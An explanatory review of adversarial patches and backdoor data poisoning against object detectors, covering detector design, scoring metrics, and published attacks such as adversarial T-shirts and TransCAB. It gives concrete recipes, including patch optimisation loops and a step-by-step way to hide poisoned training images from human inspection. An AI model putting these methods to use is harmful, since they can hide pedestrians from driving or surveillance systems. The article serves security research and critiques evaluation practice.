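# How lighting, occlusion and crowds affect adversarial and backdoor attacks on object detectors

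## What is an object detector, and what does it mean to attack one?

An object detector is a computer vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians and road signs, and surveillance systems use them to find and count people. Modern detectors are neural networks trained on photographs on which annotators have drawn the correct boxes. The usual public benchmark is COCO, a collection with 80 object classes, about 118,000 training images and an average of seven objects per image.

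Researchers have found two main ways to deliberately make a detector fail. In an adversarial attack, someone puts a computed pattern into the scene, for instance on a T-shirt, and the detector no longer reports the person wearing it. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the detector during training, so that it works normally until a chosen trigger comes into view. In both cases the pattern or trigger reaches the model through a camera, and dusk, rain or a crowd that covers half the shirt will change what the camera records. These conditions also make detectors miss people when nobody is attacking, so a test has to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the scene.

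### From a street image to a list of boxes

Suppose the detector YOLO26, a current model from the company Ultralytics, receives a street image showing a pedestrian on a crossing, a parked car, and a second pedestrian half hidden behind the car. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in detail. By default, the software first scales the image to 640 pixels a side. Layers of small learned filters then turn the pixels into feature maps, grids of numbers in which each cell summarises the part of the image around it. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger structures such as limbs and wheels.

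The model proposes one candidate box per cell on three grids, of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, which makes 8,400 candidates. Each candidate has four box coordinates and a score for every class. Many older YOLO models, and many papers on attacks, instead calculate confidence by multiplying an objectness score, for whether the box contains an object, by a classification score, for what the object is (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*).

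Most of the 8,400 candidates lie on road, wall or sky and score close to zero, so a confidence threshold of, say, 0.25 removes them. A dozen near-identical boxes might remain around the pedestrian on the crossing, with a top score of 0.91, and three around the half-hidden pedestrian, with a top score of 0.40.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then clears up the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every lower-scoring box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, moves on to the best box still left, and repeats. If all goes well, three boxes come out: two people and a car. (Two people who stand close together can lose a box at this step with no attacker involved.)

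An attacker who wants to hide the pedestrian on the crossing has to push all dozen boxes below the threshold. If the pattern suppresses only the highest-scoring box, NMS keeps the next-best one. The half-hidden pedestrian is a much easier target, since a drop from 0.40 to 0.24 is enough. Darkness, distance and occlusion all tend to lower clean scores, which brings people nearer to the threshold before any attack, but they also degrade the camera's view of the pattern. Which effect is stronger has to be tested, and may differ between detectors.

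### One-stage, two-stage and transformer designs

YOLO26 is a one-stage detector, which means its network predicts classified boxes directly from features. Two-stage detectors first propose boxes that may contain objects, then classify them. Most are modelled on the system introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). A small network slides over the feature map and evaluates nine reference boxes ("anchors") of different sizes and shapes at each of roughly 2,400 positions, or about 21,600 in all. It gives each anchor an objectness score, which estimates whether the anchor contains an object of any class. Typically, 300 of the resulting proposals go on to the second stage, which crops the matching region out of the feature map for each one, chooses a class and adjusts the box.

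Using two stages makes detection slower. *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016) explains that part of the second stage runs once for every proposal, so the running time grows with the number of proposals. The two stages also give an attacker two ways to make the detector miss a pedestrian. The first stage may fail to propose the region, or the second may label it as background.

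Transformer detectors do not use NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) started this line of work with DETR, which uses a fixed set of learned "object queries", more of them than there are objects in a typical image. Each query gathers information from the whole image and from the other queries, then outputs either one box with a class or the answer "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one prediction, and the model is penalized for any leftover prediction that is not "no object", so it learns not to produce duplicates. The original DETR matched a strong Faster R-CNN overall but did worse on small objects. *RF-DETR* (2025), a descendant, reported the best accuracy of any real-time detector on COCO at the time.

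YOLO26 blurs the boundary between the families because it has two output heads, the final layers that produce boxes. One produces the 8,400 candidates and needs NMS, while the other produces at most 300 predictions and doesn't need it. Jocher and colleagues describe the NMS-free head as the default in their June 2026 paper, but Ultralytics has switched the default in its current documentation to the head with NMS, which gains 0.6 to 0.8 points of accuracy on COCO. Two teams could therefore test "YOLO26" against the same pattern in the same crowd and run different pipelines without noticing, so an attack result is usable only if it is reported with the head as well as the model.

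Much of the evidence on attacks comes from older detector designs. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison, covering 25 one-stage, 15 two-stage and 8 transformer detectors in a simulated world. Susceptibility varied greatly, and detectors with state-of-the-art accuracy were not reliably resistant to attack. A successful attack on a 2018 YOLO model is therefore only weak evidence that a 2026 one is vulnerable.

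### Altering the scene or altering the model

An attacker implants a backdoor during training but carries out an adversarial attack at inference, when the trained model is in use (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*). The US standards agency NIST (2025) also classifies attacks by life-cycle stage, as well as by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD summary of that taxonomy, the main categories for predictive models are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. An adversarial patch is an evasion attack, and a backdoor planted through training data is a poisoning attack. Papers on detection often use "evasion" more narrowly, for attacks that hide an object.

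In an adversarial attack, the attacker does not change the model. They need control over a visible surface, such as clothing, a sign or a car door, and enough knowledge to compute a pattern that works. With a copy of the model (a "white-box" attack), they can calculate how each pixel of the pattern affects the detector's scores. Without one (a "black-box" attack), they can query the target repeatedly, which takes a lot of resources and may raise an alarm, or compute the pattern against a substitute detector and hope it also works on the target. Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who uses a substitute and has fairly limited resources, with one substitute model and one public set of low-resolution photographs.

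Once the pattern is on a wall or shirt, the attacker has little further influence. The threat model in *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) assumes that the patch is fixed and that the attacker cannot adapt it as the camera moves. The viewing angle and distance depend mostly on the camera and the traffic, and the attacker has little control over the lighting without bringing a light source.

A backdoor attacker needs access much earlier, somewhere in the supply chain of the model. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, distinguish three routes:

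- Data outsourcing. The victim buys or commissions annotated images, and the attacker slips altered ones among them. The attacker has no say in how the training runs and need not know the details of the model.
- Model outsourcing. The victim supplies the data and specifies the architecture, and a third party does the training. If that party is the attacker, they can alter the data and also the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise.
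- Pretrained models. The victim downloads a finished detector and trains it further to add new classes. An attacker who made the original has much the same powers as in model outsourcing, but the backdoor has to survive the victim's own training.

The trigger can be an ordinary object. Ma and colleagues used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. They didn't need to compute a special pattern, because altered training data had taught the detector to ignore anyone wearing that shirt. They therefore expect backdoors to work better in real-world conditions than adversarial patches, whose pattern, shape and size are optimised against a particular model. This is plausible, but the camera still has to capture the shirt clearly enough for the detector to recognise it.

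The attacker also wants the tampering to stay unnoticed, so the detector must perform normally on ordinary images. On a standard test set, the clean version of one detector in the study scored 86.19 for accuracy and the backdoored version 86.14, so a buyer who checked only ordinary accuracy would not detect the backdoor.

Both types of attack can have several goals. A hiding attack, also called cloaking or disappearance, aims to prevent any detection of an object. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a backdoor triggered by a company uniform could make a self-driving car overlook every employee wearing it. A misclassification attack leaves the box in place but changes its label. One early backdoor made a detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Attackers can also try to make the detector report an object that isn't there, so that a car brakes for nothing, or displace a box so that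 it sits beside a pedestrian or covers only part of them. Hiding has received the most attention in work on people, and displacement matters mainly because common metrics count it as hiding.

### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, evaluators first have to decide when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

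IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and it falls quickly when a predicted box is misplaced. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, a prediction of the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right has an IoU of only 0.43.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection, shows the standard procedure. It discards boxes below a confidence threshold, sorts the rest by score, and matches each in turn to the real pedestrian it overlaps most, provided that the IoU is at least 0.5. A match is a true positive (TP), a box without a match is a false positive (FP), and a pedestrian without a match is a false negative (FN). From these counts follow:

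- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of predicted boxes that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects found;
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 − recall.

All of them depend on the confidence threshold. Raising it makes the detector report fewer nonexistent pedestrians but miss more real ones. Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a single threshold by taking the area under the precision-recall curve, which is traced as the threshold falls. mAP is the mean AP over all classes, and COCO's main figure also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

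AP is a good general summary of detector performance but a rather poor measure of attacks. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) notes that AP depends on factors including confidence ranking, box geometry and how the software interpolates the curve. A pattern that makes the detector report phantom pedestrians lowers AP without hiding anybody. Lian and colleagues prefer recall for this reason, since the share of objects that the detector misses is 1 − recall. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) instead measures how far the patch lowers the objectness score. This reveals effects too weak to push the score below the detection threshold, but a large drop in score does not necessarily mean that the detector missed any vehicle.

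Researchers who study pedestrian detection often use the log-average miss rate instead. This is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings, which range from one false positive per hundred images to one per image. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) gives the formula. *SecMLOps* (2026) explains that the metric suits driving because a car can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms per image.

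### Two formulas for attack success

Papers on attacks usually report an attack success rate (ASR), and the term covers at least two different calculations. Ma and colleagues count frames of video:

ASR (frame share) = frames in which no box matches the target / all frames tested

A box matches if its IoU with the target is at least 0.5. Lian and colleagues compare two runs of the detector, where M can be recall, mAP or another metric:

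ASR (relative) = 1 − M under attack / M when clean

Cao and colleagues object to the matching rule in the first kind of formula. If a patch shrinks the box around a pedestrian until it covers only the head and chest, with an IoU of 0.45, the formula counts the attack as successful, even though a car would presumably still brake. The same happens when the patch splits one good box into several small ones. Their stricter alternative treats a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches them, and counts an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. Counting by image raises the success rate in crowds. If each of ten people in an image independently has a 10% chance of vanishing, 65% of such images count as successes.

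The choice between formulas can reverse a conclusion about lighting. Take an invented test in which every frame contains one pedestrian, and the same patch is tried by day and by night:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Recall without the patch | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Recall with the patch | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ASR (frame share) | 40% | 80% |
| ASR (relative) | 33% | 50% |
| Loss of recall | 30 points | 20 points |

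The patch is more dangerous at night by either ASR, but more dangerous by day when measured by lost recall. Out of 100 pedestrians, it makes the detector miss 30 more in daylight and only 20 more in the dark, where the detector already missed 60 without the patch. The relative formula measures the share of otherwise detected pedestrians that the patch hides, and the loss in points measures how many more people go undetected. The frame share combines misses caused by the patch with misses caused by darkness. Somebody deciding whether a vehicle may drive after dark needs recall both with and without the patch, because all the other rows can be calculated from those two figures, but the figures can't be recovered from an ASR of 50% alone.

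Some recent studies compare results with and without the patch. Yuan and Zhang report "attack gain", the ASR with the patch minus the failure rate in the same views without it. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), which tests driving systems that describe the road in words, reports how many percentage points the patch lowers detection.

A safety audit with no attacker shows how much the clean baseline matters. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) ran an unmodified detector on driving images selected for occlusion, small pedestrians and crowds, and the detector missed 87.3% of the pedestrians. On those images, a patch that did nothing would have a per-pedestrian ASR of 87.3% by the first formula and an attack gain of zero.

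## How does a printed pattern hide a person from a detector?

An attacker computes an adversarial patch with the same tools that train a detector. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on photographs. To make a patch, the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pattern's pixels until the detector's score for the person falls. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) introduced this attack for people. Earlier work on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, build and pose, so one pattern has to work on many bodies.

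Their attack on the one-stage detector YOLOv2 runs as a loop:

1. Software runs the detector over a collection of photographs and notes the box around each person.
2. It takes the current patch, which starts as random pixels, rotates it by up to 20 degrees, resizes it, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise.
3. It pastes the result onto the middle of each person and runs the detector again.
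4. It works backwards through the network to calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the score, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. It repeats this with new photographs and new random changes.

The attacker doesn't need annotated images, because the detector supplies the boxes. They can use footage from the place where they plan to wear the pattern.

### The objective, term by term

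The loop searches for the patch P that minimises

E[ S(A(P, x, t)) ] + α · N(P) + β · V(P)

- P is the patch, a grid of pixel colours.
- x is a photograph from the training collection, and t is one random set of changes to angle, size, brightness and noise.
- A(P, x, t) is the photograph after the software has applied the changes t to the patch and pasted it onto the person.
- S is the score that the attacker wants to lower, such as the highest objectness score in the image.
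- E is the average over many random draws of x and t.
- N(P) measures how hard the patch is to print. For every pixel it takes the distance to the nearest colour that the printer can produce, and adds these up: N(P) = Σ min |p − c|, where p is a pixel and c runs over the printable colours.
- V(P), the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ: V(P) = Σ √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²). It is low for smooth patterns and high for noisy ones.
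- α and β set how much printability and smoothness count against attack strength. Thys and colleagues chose them by trial.

Researchers call the averaging in the first term "expectation over transformation". Lee and Kolter (2019) write it out explicitly in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*. They sampled tilts of up to 5 degrees, rotations in the image plane of up to 10 degrees, patch sizes from 80 to 120 pixels, and brightness multipliers from 0.4 to 1.6.

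The choice of S makes a large difference. Thys and colleagues compared three versions on photographs of pedestrians, taking the detector's output on the unaltered photographs as the truth, so that clean recall was 100% by definition. A patch of random noise lowered recall to 87%. Minimising the class score brought it to 78%, minimising the product of class score and objectness to 39%, and minimising objectness alone to 26%. The noise patch is the fairest comparison here, since covering part of someone's body costs some detections whatever the pattern. (Against YOLO26, an attacker can target only the class scores.)

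The smoothness term helps the pattern survive printing and filming. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested different weights for it. With a low weight, the pattern hid the wearer in 82% of digitally altered frames but only 51% of real ones. Tripling the weight lowered the digital rate to 74% but raised the physical rate to 57%, probably because real cameras don't capture very fine detail well. An attacker who tuned the pattern on digital results alone would therefore have chosen the lower weight, which worked less well on a real shirt.

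### Why the random changes matter

The average covers only the changes that the software samples. If the software varies brightness between 0.4 and 1.6 times the original, it never tests the patch in deep shadow, so it doesn't optimise for patterns that work there. The finished patch might still work in shadow by chance.

Thys and colleagues always placed the patch on the middle of the person while optimising it. When it failed on test photographs, it was usually off-centre, and the printed version also seemed to depend on the person holding it in the right place.

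In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage clothing to hide people from drone cameras, where a person's apparent size changes with altitude. The pattern hid the person from Faster R-CNN in 93% of rendered test cases when training included figures at several sizes, and in 59% without this variation.

Preparing a pattern for more conditions also weakens it, because a single fixed pattern has to compromise between them. Lee and Kolter worked on a patch that suppresses every detection in an image without covering any of the objects. An idealised version, placed in a fixed corner and using pixel values that no printer or screen could reproduce, cut the mAP of YOLOv3 from 55.4 to 0.25. With printable colours and random positions, angles and brightness, the patch cut it to 13.8. That is still a severe loss, but it shows that the attack was weaker even before the patch was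 printed.

### From cardboard to clothing

Thys and colleagues printed their patch on a board about 40 cm square, held it in front of the body, and filmed the result. They report that it worked "quite well" but give no success rate, so the evidence for this patch, the first physical one against person detectors, is example footage.

A T-shirt's wrinkles change as the wearer moves, and rotating and resizing a flat patch doesn't reproduce them. Xu and colleagues filmed people in a shirt printed with a checkerboard, tracked how its corners moved between frames, and fitted a smooth warp (a "thin plate spline") to the movement. During optimisation they applied these warps to the pattern as further random changes. They also printed 960 colour samples on a shirt, photographed them, and fitted a formula that predicts how each digital colour will look on cloth. They used this formula in place of the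 printability term.

They then filmed 24 test videos, 928 frames in all, in which two or three people walked together and one wore the shirt. The shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames, compared with 37% for a shirt designed without accounting for how cloth warps and 18% for one made with the method of Thys and colleagues. A shirt designed for Faster R-CNN hid its wearer from that detector in 47% of frames. Both detectors found more than 97% of people in normal clothing, so the scene can explain few of the misses. However, the confidence threshold of 0.7 was rather high, which helps the attacker because a person detected with a score of 0.65 counts as hidden.

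The shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees from head-on and 4 metres away. At 30 degrees, the wearer's body hid part of the pattern and success dropped sharply. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to make a printed pattern that works from any viewing angle. A camera at someone's side sees only a fragment of a patch on their chest. Covering the garment with copies of the patch helps only partly, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies. In a digital test, Thys and colleagues' original patch lowered the AP of YOLOv2 from 1.0 to 0.35, but random crops from a tiled version lowered it only to 0.83.

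One way to make any piece of a printed cloth hide the wearer is to optimise a small tile whose edges join up, like wallpaper, and to test a different random crop of the repeating pattern at each step. Random crops of this texture lowered the detector's average precision (AP) to 0.36, almost as far as the intact patch did.

For the physical test, three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Each garment's score was the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer, averaged over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The T-shirt scored 0.74, against 0.09 for a shirt with random colours. A dress scored 0.89 and a skirt 0.29, since more of the pattern is visible on a larger garment. The mean was close to 1 from the front and back, but lower from the side, where less cloth is visible.

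The attack still weakened with distance, its score falling from 0.79 at 1.6 metres to 0.26 at 7 metres. A shirt that works from every side of a small room may therefore do little on a street, where the camera is usually much further away.

### AdvReal, TriPatch and VFACamou

Recent methods simulate more physical conditions while optimising the pattern. *AdvReal* (2025) describes a system that renders a 3D person in a shirt and trousers, adds folds where the cloth is under stress, and adjusts the figure's brightness and contrast to match a background photograph taken from a car. About a fifth of the 562 backgrounds had poor light. The system optimises the pattern on these rendered scenes and on flat photographs at the same time.

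In rendered tests, a pattern made for YOLOv2 succeeded in 89% of cases on that detector and in 51% to 78% on seven others. Plain white, grey and noise patches succeeded in about 1% or less on YOLOv2 and at most 10% on the others. Three older designs did much worse on YOLOv2 than their own papers might suggest. The patch of Thys and colleagues succeeded in 34% of cases, the T-shirt of Xu and colleagues in 25%, and the texture of Hu and colleagues in 56%. This comparison favours the new method, because its pattern was trained on the kind of rendered scene used in the test. The modules for wrinkles and lighting may matter less than the design suggests. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 87% with these modules and a further one for transfer switched off, and 94% with all of them on.

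A bigger problem is how *AdvReal* measures success. It normally counts a person as hidden if no confident box reaches an IoU of 0.5. By that rule, a pattern made for Faster R-CNN succeeded against it in 99.6% of cases, which the paper describes as nearly complete suppression of the detector's output. At an IoU threshold of 0.1, the same pattern succeeded in only 6.7%, so the detector still drew a box on part of the person in the great majority of cases. Cao and colleagues' objection to the usual matching rule applies here.

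Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, present a patch called TriPatch. They argue that lowering confidence alone leaves the other parts of the detector free to compensate, so they add up four losses:

L = λ₁ · L(det) + λ₂ · L(iou) + λ₃ · L(nms) + λ₄ · L(app)

L(det) is the average confidence of the boxes labelled "person". L(iou) is the overlap of these boxes with the real person, weighted by confidence, so minimising it moves confident boxes away from the person. L(app) keeps the patch near mid-grey brightness on average, with some contrast and smooth transitions. The λs are weights.

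L(nms) penalises overlap between pairs of high-scoring boxes. The paper presents this as a way to make NMS delete the boxes, but reducing overlap should make NMS keep more of them. The term also falls when the boxes' scores fall, which may be why it helps. Removing any one of the first three losses weakened the attack on YOLOv5.

TriPatch lowered mAP on photographs of pedestrians to 0.9% for YOLOv2, 7.0% for YOLOv9 and 28.4% for Faster R-CNN when it was trained on the same detector it attacked. Clean mAP was set to 100% by definition.

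VFACamou covers a whole outfit. Its software renders a moving person from all sides and from slightly above, estimates the light in the background, and builds the pattern from military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow. The main loss is the largest IoU between the real person and any confident "person" box, and it seems effective. On Faster R-CNN in the digital test, the success rate stayed at about 93% whether the IoU threshold was 0.01 or 0.5, so the detector either missed the person or called them something else.

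The physical tests are much thinner than the digital ones:

| | Detectors in digital tests | Physical trials | Clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvReal* | Eight: six YOLO versions up to YOLOv12, Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR | 111 images per pattern at 2, 3 and 4 m; ten videos per pattern of a wearer turning | White, grey and noise patches, digital only |
| TriPatch, by Yan and colleagues | Eight: seven YOLO versions up to YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN | 180: 20 at each of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 m) and three angles | Digital: own clean detections, set to 100%. Physical: people without a patch, no rate given |
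| VFACamou, by Yan and colleagues | Eight, including Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv3, v8 and v9 | Drone video of one wearer, scored on five detectors | None for the drone video |

The abstract of *AdvReal* reports a 70% success rate on YOLOv12 "in physical scenarios", but this figure comes from the rendered test. The physical test at different distances used YOLOv5. In good light, clothes with the pattern made for YOLOv2 succeeded in 81% of images at 2 metres, 93% at 3 metres and 97% at 4 metres, while the success rate of Hu and colleagues' texture fell from 97% to 21% over the same range.

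The test included no one in plain clothes, but an older natural-looking pattern gives a rough baseline. At 4 metres the detector found the person wearing the older pattern every time, so the 97% must be almost entirely due to the new pattern. At 2 metres it missed the older pattern's wearer in 65% of images. Either the older pattern works at close range or the detector has trouble with people so near the camera. Without a plain-clothes control, there is no way to tell how much of the 81% is due to the attack.

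TriPatch worked best from straight ahead at 1 to 1.5 metres. The paper describes 1.5 metres as "far-range", which may suit a doorway camera, but results at that distance are very weak evidence about driving. Each condition also had only 20 trials, so 18 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%.

Requiring a pattern to look natural usually weakens an attack, because it rules out most of the patterns the optimiser could otherwise choose. In *Diff-NAT*, Yan, Zou and colleagues use an image generator to reduce this loss of effectiveness. They adjust both the generated picture and the kind of thing it shows, so a dog can gradually turn into a bird if birds fool the detector better. This lowered the AP of YOLOv2 to 4.4, compared with 9.7 for the best earlier natural-looking method.

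### Why patterns transfer poorly to other detectors

All these patterns follow the gradient of a particular network. The optimiser finds whatever combination of edges and colours lowers that network's score, including quirks that another network, with a different structure and different learned filters, doesn't share. Hu and colleagues made shirts for several detectors and filmed each against the others. The figures are mean success rates over the nine thresholds:

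| Shirt made for | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The shirt made for YOLOv2 was useless against the two-stage detectors, while the shirt made for Faster R-CNN worked fairly well on most of the others. An attacker who doesn't know the target detector would do much better to design the pattern for Faster R-CNN, at least among these models. VFACamou shows a similar asymmetry. Its pattern for Faster R-CNN succeeded in 66% of cases on YOLOv8, about as often as the pattern made for YOLOv8. On YOLOv9, the Faster R-CNN pattern succeeded in 56% of cases and the YOLOv8 pattern in only 14%.

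A pattern can be too specialised to work well even on the detector it was trained to fool, if people appear at a different size than in training. YOLOv3 predicts boxes on three grids, for large, medium and small objects, and the medium grid handled most people in the training photographs. People appeared larger in the test videos, so a different grid handled them. Hu and colleagues had to halve the size of the video frames before running YOLOv3, and their score of 0.70 for that detector depends on this adjustment. A real attacker has no control over how a camera system resizes its images.

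*AdvReal* suggests that two-stage detectors are more resistant because the proposal stage filters out the patch's influence, and that transformers dilute it by drawing on the whole image. The evidence is weak because the main comparison used patterns made for YOLOv2. Attacks that target Faster R-CNN directly have achieved success rates above 90%, both on film in Hu and colleagues' work and in VFACamou's digital test. The apparent resistance may mostly reflect how much these detectors differ from the one the attacker trained on.

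Xu and colleagues found that shirts optimised against either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other detector in only 10% to 13% of digital frames. The usual remedy is to optimise one pattern against several detectors at once. Their joint pattern reached 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN, well below the 74% and 61% of the patterns specialised for each detector. *AdvReal* saves computation by using a single network and randomly disturbing its layers during optimisation, so that the pattern has to fool many slightly different versions of it.

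Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and tested it on SSD, a one-stage detector not used in training. SSD's mAP on COCO was 32 with the patch and 57 with a plain grey square in its place, so a good deal of the effect transferred to SSD.

The transfer results for TriPatch are hard to use because the paper contradicts itself about which axis of the table shows the detector under attack. A patch made for YOLOv2 leaves Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 1.2% according to the table's labels, but 44% according to the text. The 44% figure fits better with Hu and colleagues' measurements, and it would make transfer from YOLOv2 to a two-stage detector far weaker than the labels imply.

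## How is a backdoor planted in an object detector?

A backdoor attacker picks a trigger, perhaps a blue square or an ordinary T-shirt, and teaches the detector to react to it, rather than computing a pattern against a finished detector. The attacker usually does this through data poisoning, which means putting the trigger into some of the training images and changing their annotations to describe the desired output.

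Backdoor research began with image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. An attacker who wants a classifier to read stop signs as speed limits pastes the trigger onto pictures of stop signs and changes each label. A detector's training image comes with a list of labelled boxes, and the attacker can add a box, delete one or change its class. The detector also has to learn which objects in view the trigger affects. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of these options.

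### Editing the list of boxes

Each annotation consists of a class and the coordinates of two corners of a box. Chan and colleagues paste a small trigger into a share of the training images and edit the annotations in one of four ways:

| Attack | Position of the trigger | Change to the annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Anywhere in the image | Add a box of the target class around the trigger |
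| Regional misclassification | Top-left corner of each object's box | Change the class of these objects, keep their coordinates |
| Global misclassification | Top-left corner of the image, once | Change the class of every object in the image |
| Object disappearance (a hiding attack) | Top-left corner of each box of the target class | Delete these boxes |

The victim then trains the detector in the normal way. Training penalises the detector for missing an annotated object and for reporting one where there is no annotation. In a disappearance attack with "person" as the target class, the detector therefore learns from clean photographs to report people, but in poisoned ones, reporting the person with the trigger counts as an error because that person is not annotated. The trigger is the one reliable difference between the two cases, so the detector can fit both by learning to treat a person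 with the trigger as background while still detecting everyone else.

Chan and colleagues tested the attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 and found that further training on a different, clean dataset did not remove the backdoor. However, their triggers were digital. *CIS-BA* (2025), a later backdoor study, notes that the attacker must edit the image to insert such triggers, which makes them less useful against a real camera.

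Other attacks go beyond these four. One, Detector Collapse, uses a single backdoor to cause false labels, disappearances and phantom objects across a whole scene, according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026). Cheng, Shen and colleagues point out in *ODSCAN* that this variety makes it harder to scan a finished model for backdoors, since the scanner has to consider which boxes an attack might affect.

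### What the attacker has to control

An attacker needs less access when the victim outsources data than when the victim outsources training or uses a pretrained model. Chan and colleagues assume that the attacker releases a poisoned dataset on the internet and has no access to the training. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defence, still treats data poisoning as the main threat.

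*TransCAB* (2022) lists several ways to get poisoned images into a dataset. Paid annotators or volunteers can submit them, an insider can add them, or an attacker can put them on the web and wait for somebody to collect them. However, a person without a box looks like an annotation mistake, which a manual check could catch. When Amazon Mechanical Turk workers annotated FLIC, a dataset of people, the curators checked the results by hand and rejected some images.

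An attacker who does the training can poison half the dataset, because the victim never has to see the poisoned images. Three methods that aim to be robust to physical variation rely on this access: *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023), *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) and *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026). The first and third assume that the attacker publishes a finished model for others to download.

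| | Attacker controls | Training data | Poisoning rate | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TransCAB* | Images and annotations | PASCAL VOC, 14,041 images | From about 0.1% | 16 videos of people |
| Qian and colleagues | Data and training | COCO | 1% to 50%, counted by box | Nine phone videos of people |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Data, training and loss function | COCO; Mapillary traffic signs | 50% | Photographs of traffic signs |
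| Liu and colleagues | Data and training | COCO | 30% for misclassification, 70% for hiding | None |

### Poisoned images with correct annotations

*TransCAB* gets around human inspection by exploiting the step in which software shrinks each image to the detector's input size. If it shrinks a photograph to a fifth of its width and height, every 25 pixels become one, and simple linear interpolation reads at most four of the 25. An attacker who changes mainly those pixels can make the small image differ from the large one. The attack works as follows:

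1. The attacker photographs a scene with, say, a bicycle, a bystander and a person in the trigger T-shirt.
2. They erase the person in the T-shirt with an editing tool that fills the gap with background. They keep this edited picture several times larger than the original photograph.
3. They compute the smallest change to the large picture that makes its shrunken version match the original photograph, including the erased person.
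4. They annotate the bicycle and the bystander, which are the only objects that the large picture appears to show.

Step 3 solves

min ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

where S is the large edited picture, Δ the change, T the small original photograph, and ε the largest difference allowed at any pixel after shrinking.

An inspector who opens the large image finds nothing wrong with the annotations. During training, the software shrinks the image, the person in the T-shirt reappears without a box, and the detector learns to ignore them. To cause misclassification instead, the attacker replaces the person with a dining table in step 2 and annotates the table.

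Twenty such images among 14,041 were enough to plant a hiding backdoor in YOLOv4, but how well it worked depended heavily on which images were chosen. Of ten detectors, each trained with a different random set of 20, one missed the T-shirt's wearer 94% of the time and another only 59%. The more effective set had more front views, which show the cartoon bear on the shirt, and covered the scenes more evenly. Detectors trained with three sets that had both features missed the wearer 90% to 94% of the time on average, with rates in individual videos ranging from 52% to 100%.

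These figures probably overstate how well the attack works. The poisoned photographs seem to come from the same six kinds of scene as the test videos, so the backdoor may work less well in a new place. There is also no figure for how often a clean detector missed the same people. The images did not always transfer between detectors. One set succeeded 95% of the time on YOLOv4 but only 36% of the time on CenterNet, another one-stage detector, which needed a higher poisoning rate.

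The attacker also has to know the input size and the resizing method. Most victims probably use the defaults, which are public, and an attacker could prepare separate images for three common sizes, about 60 images in all. But the attack fails if the victim trains at an unusual size, or first resizes every image to random intermediate dimensions that aren't whole multiples of the final ones. Random resizing takes almost no effort, but it doesn't stop cruder poisoning that nobody checks for.

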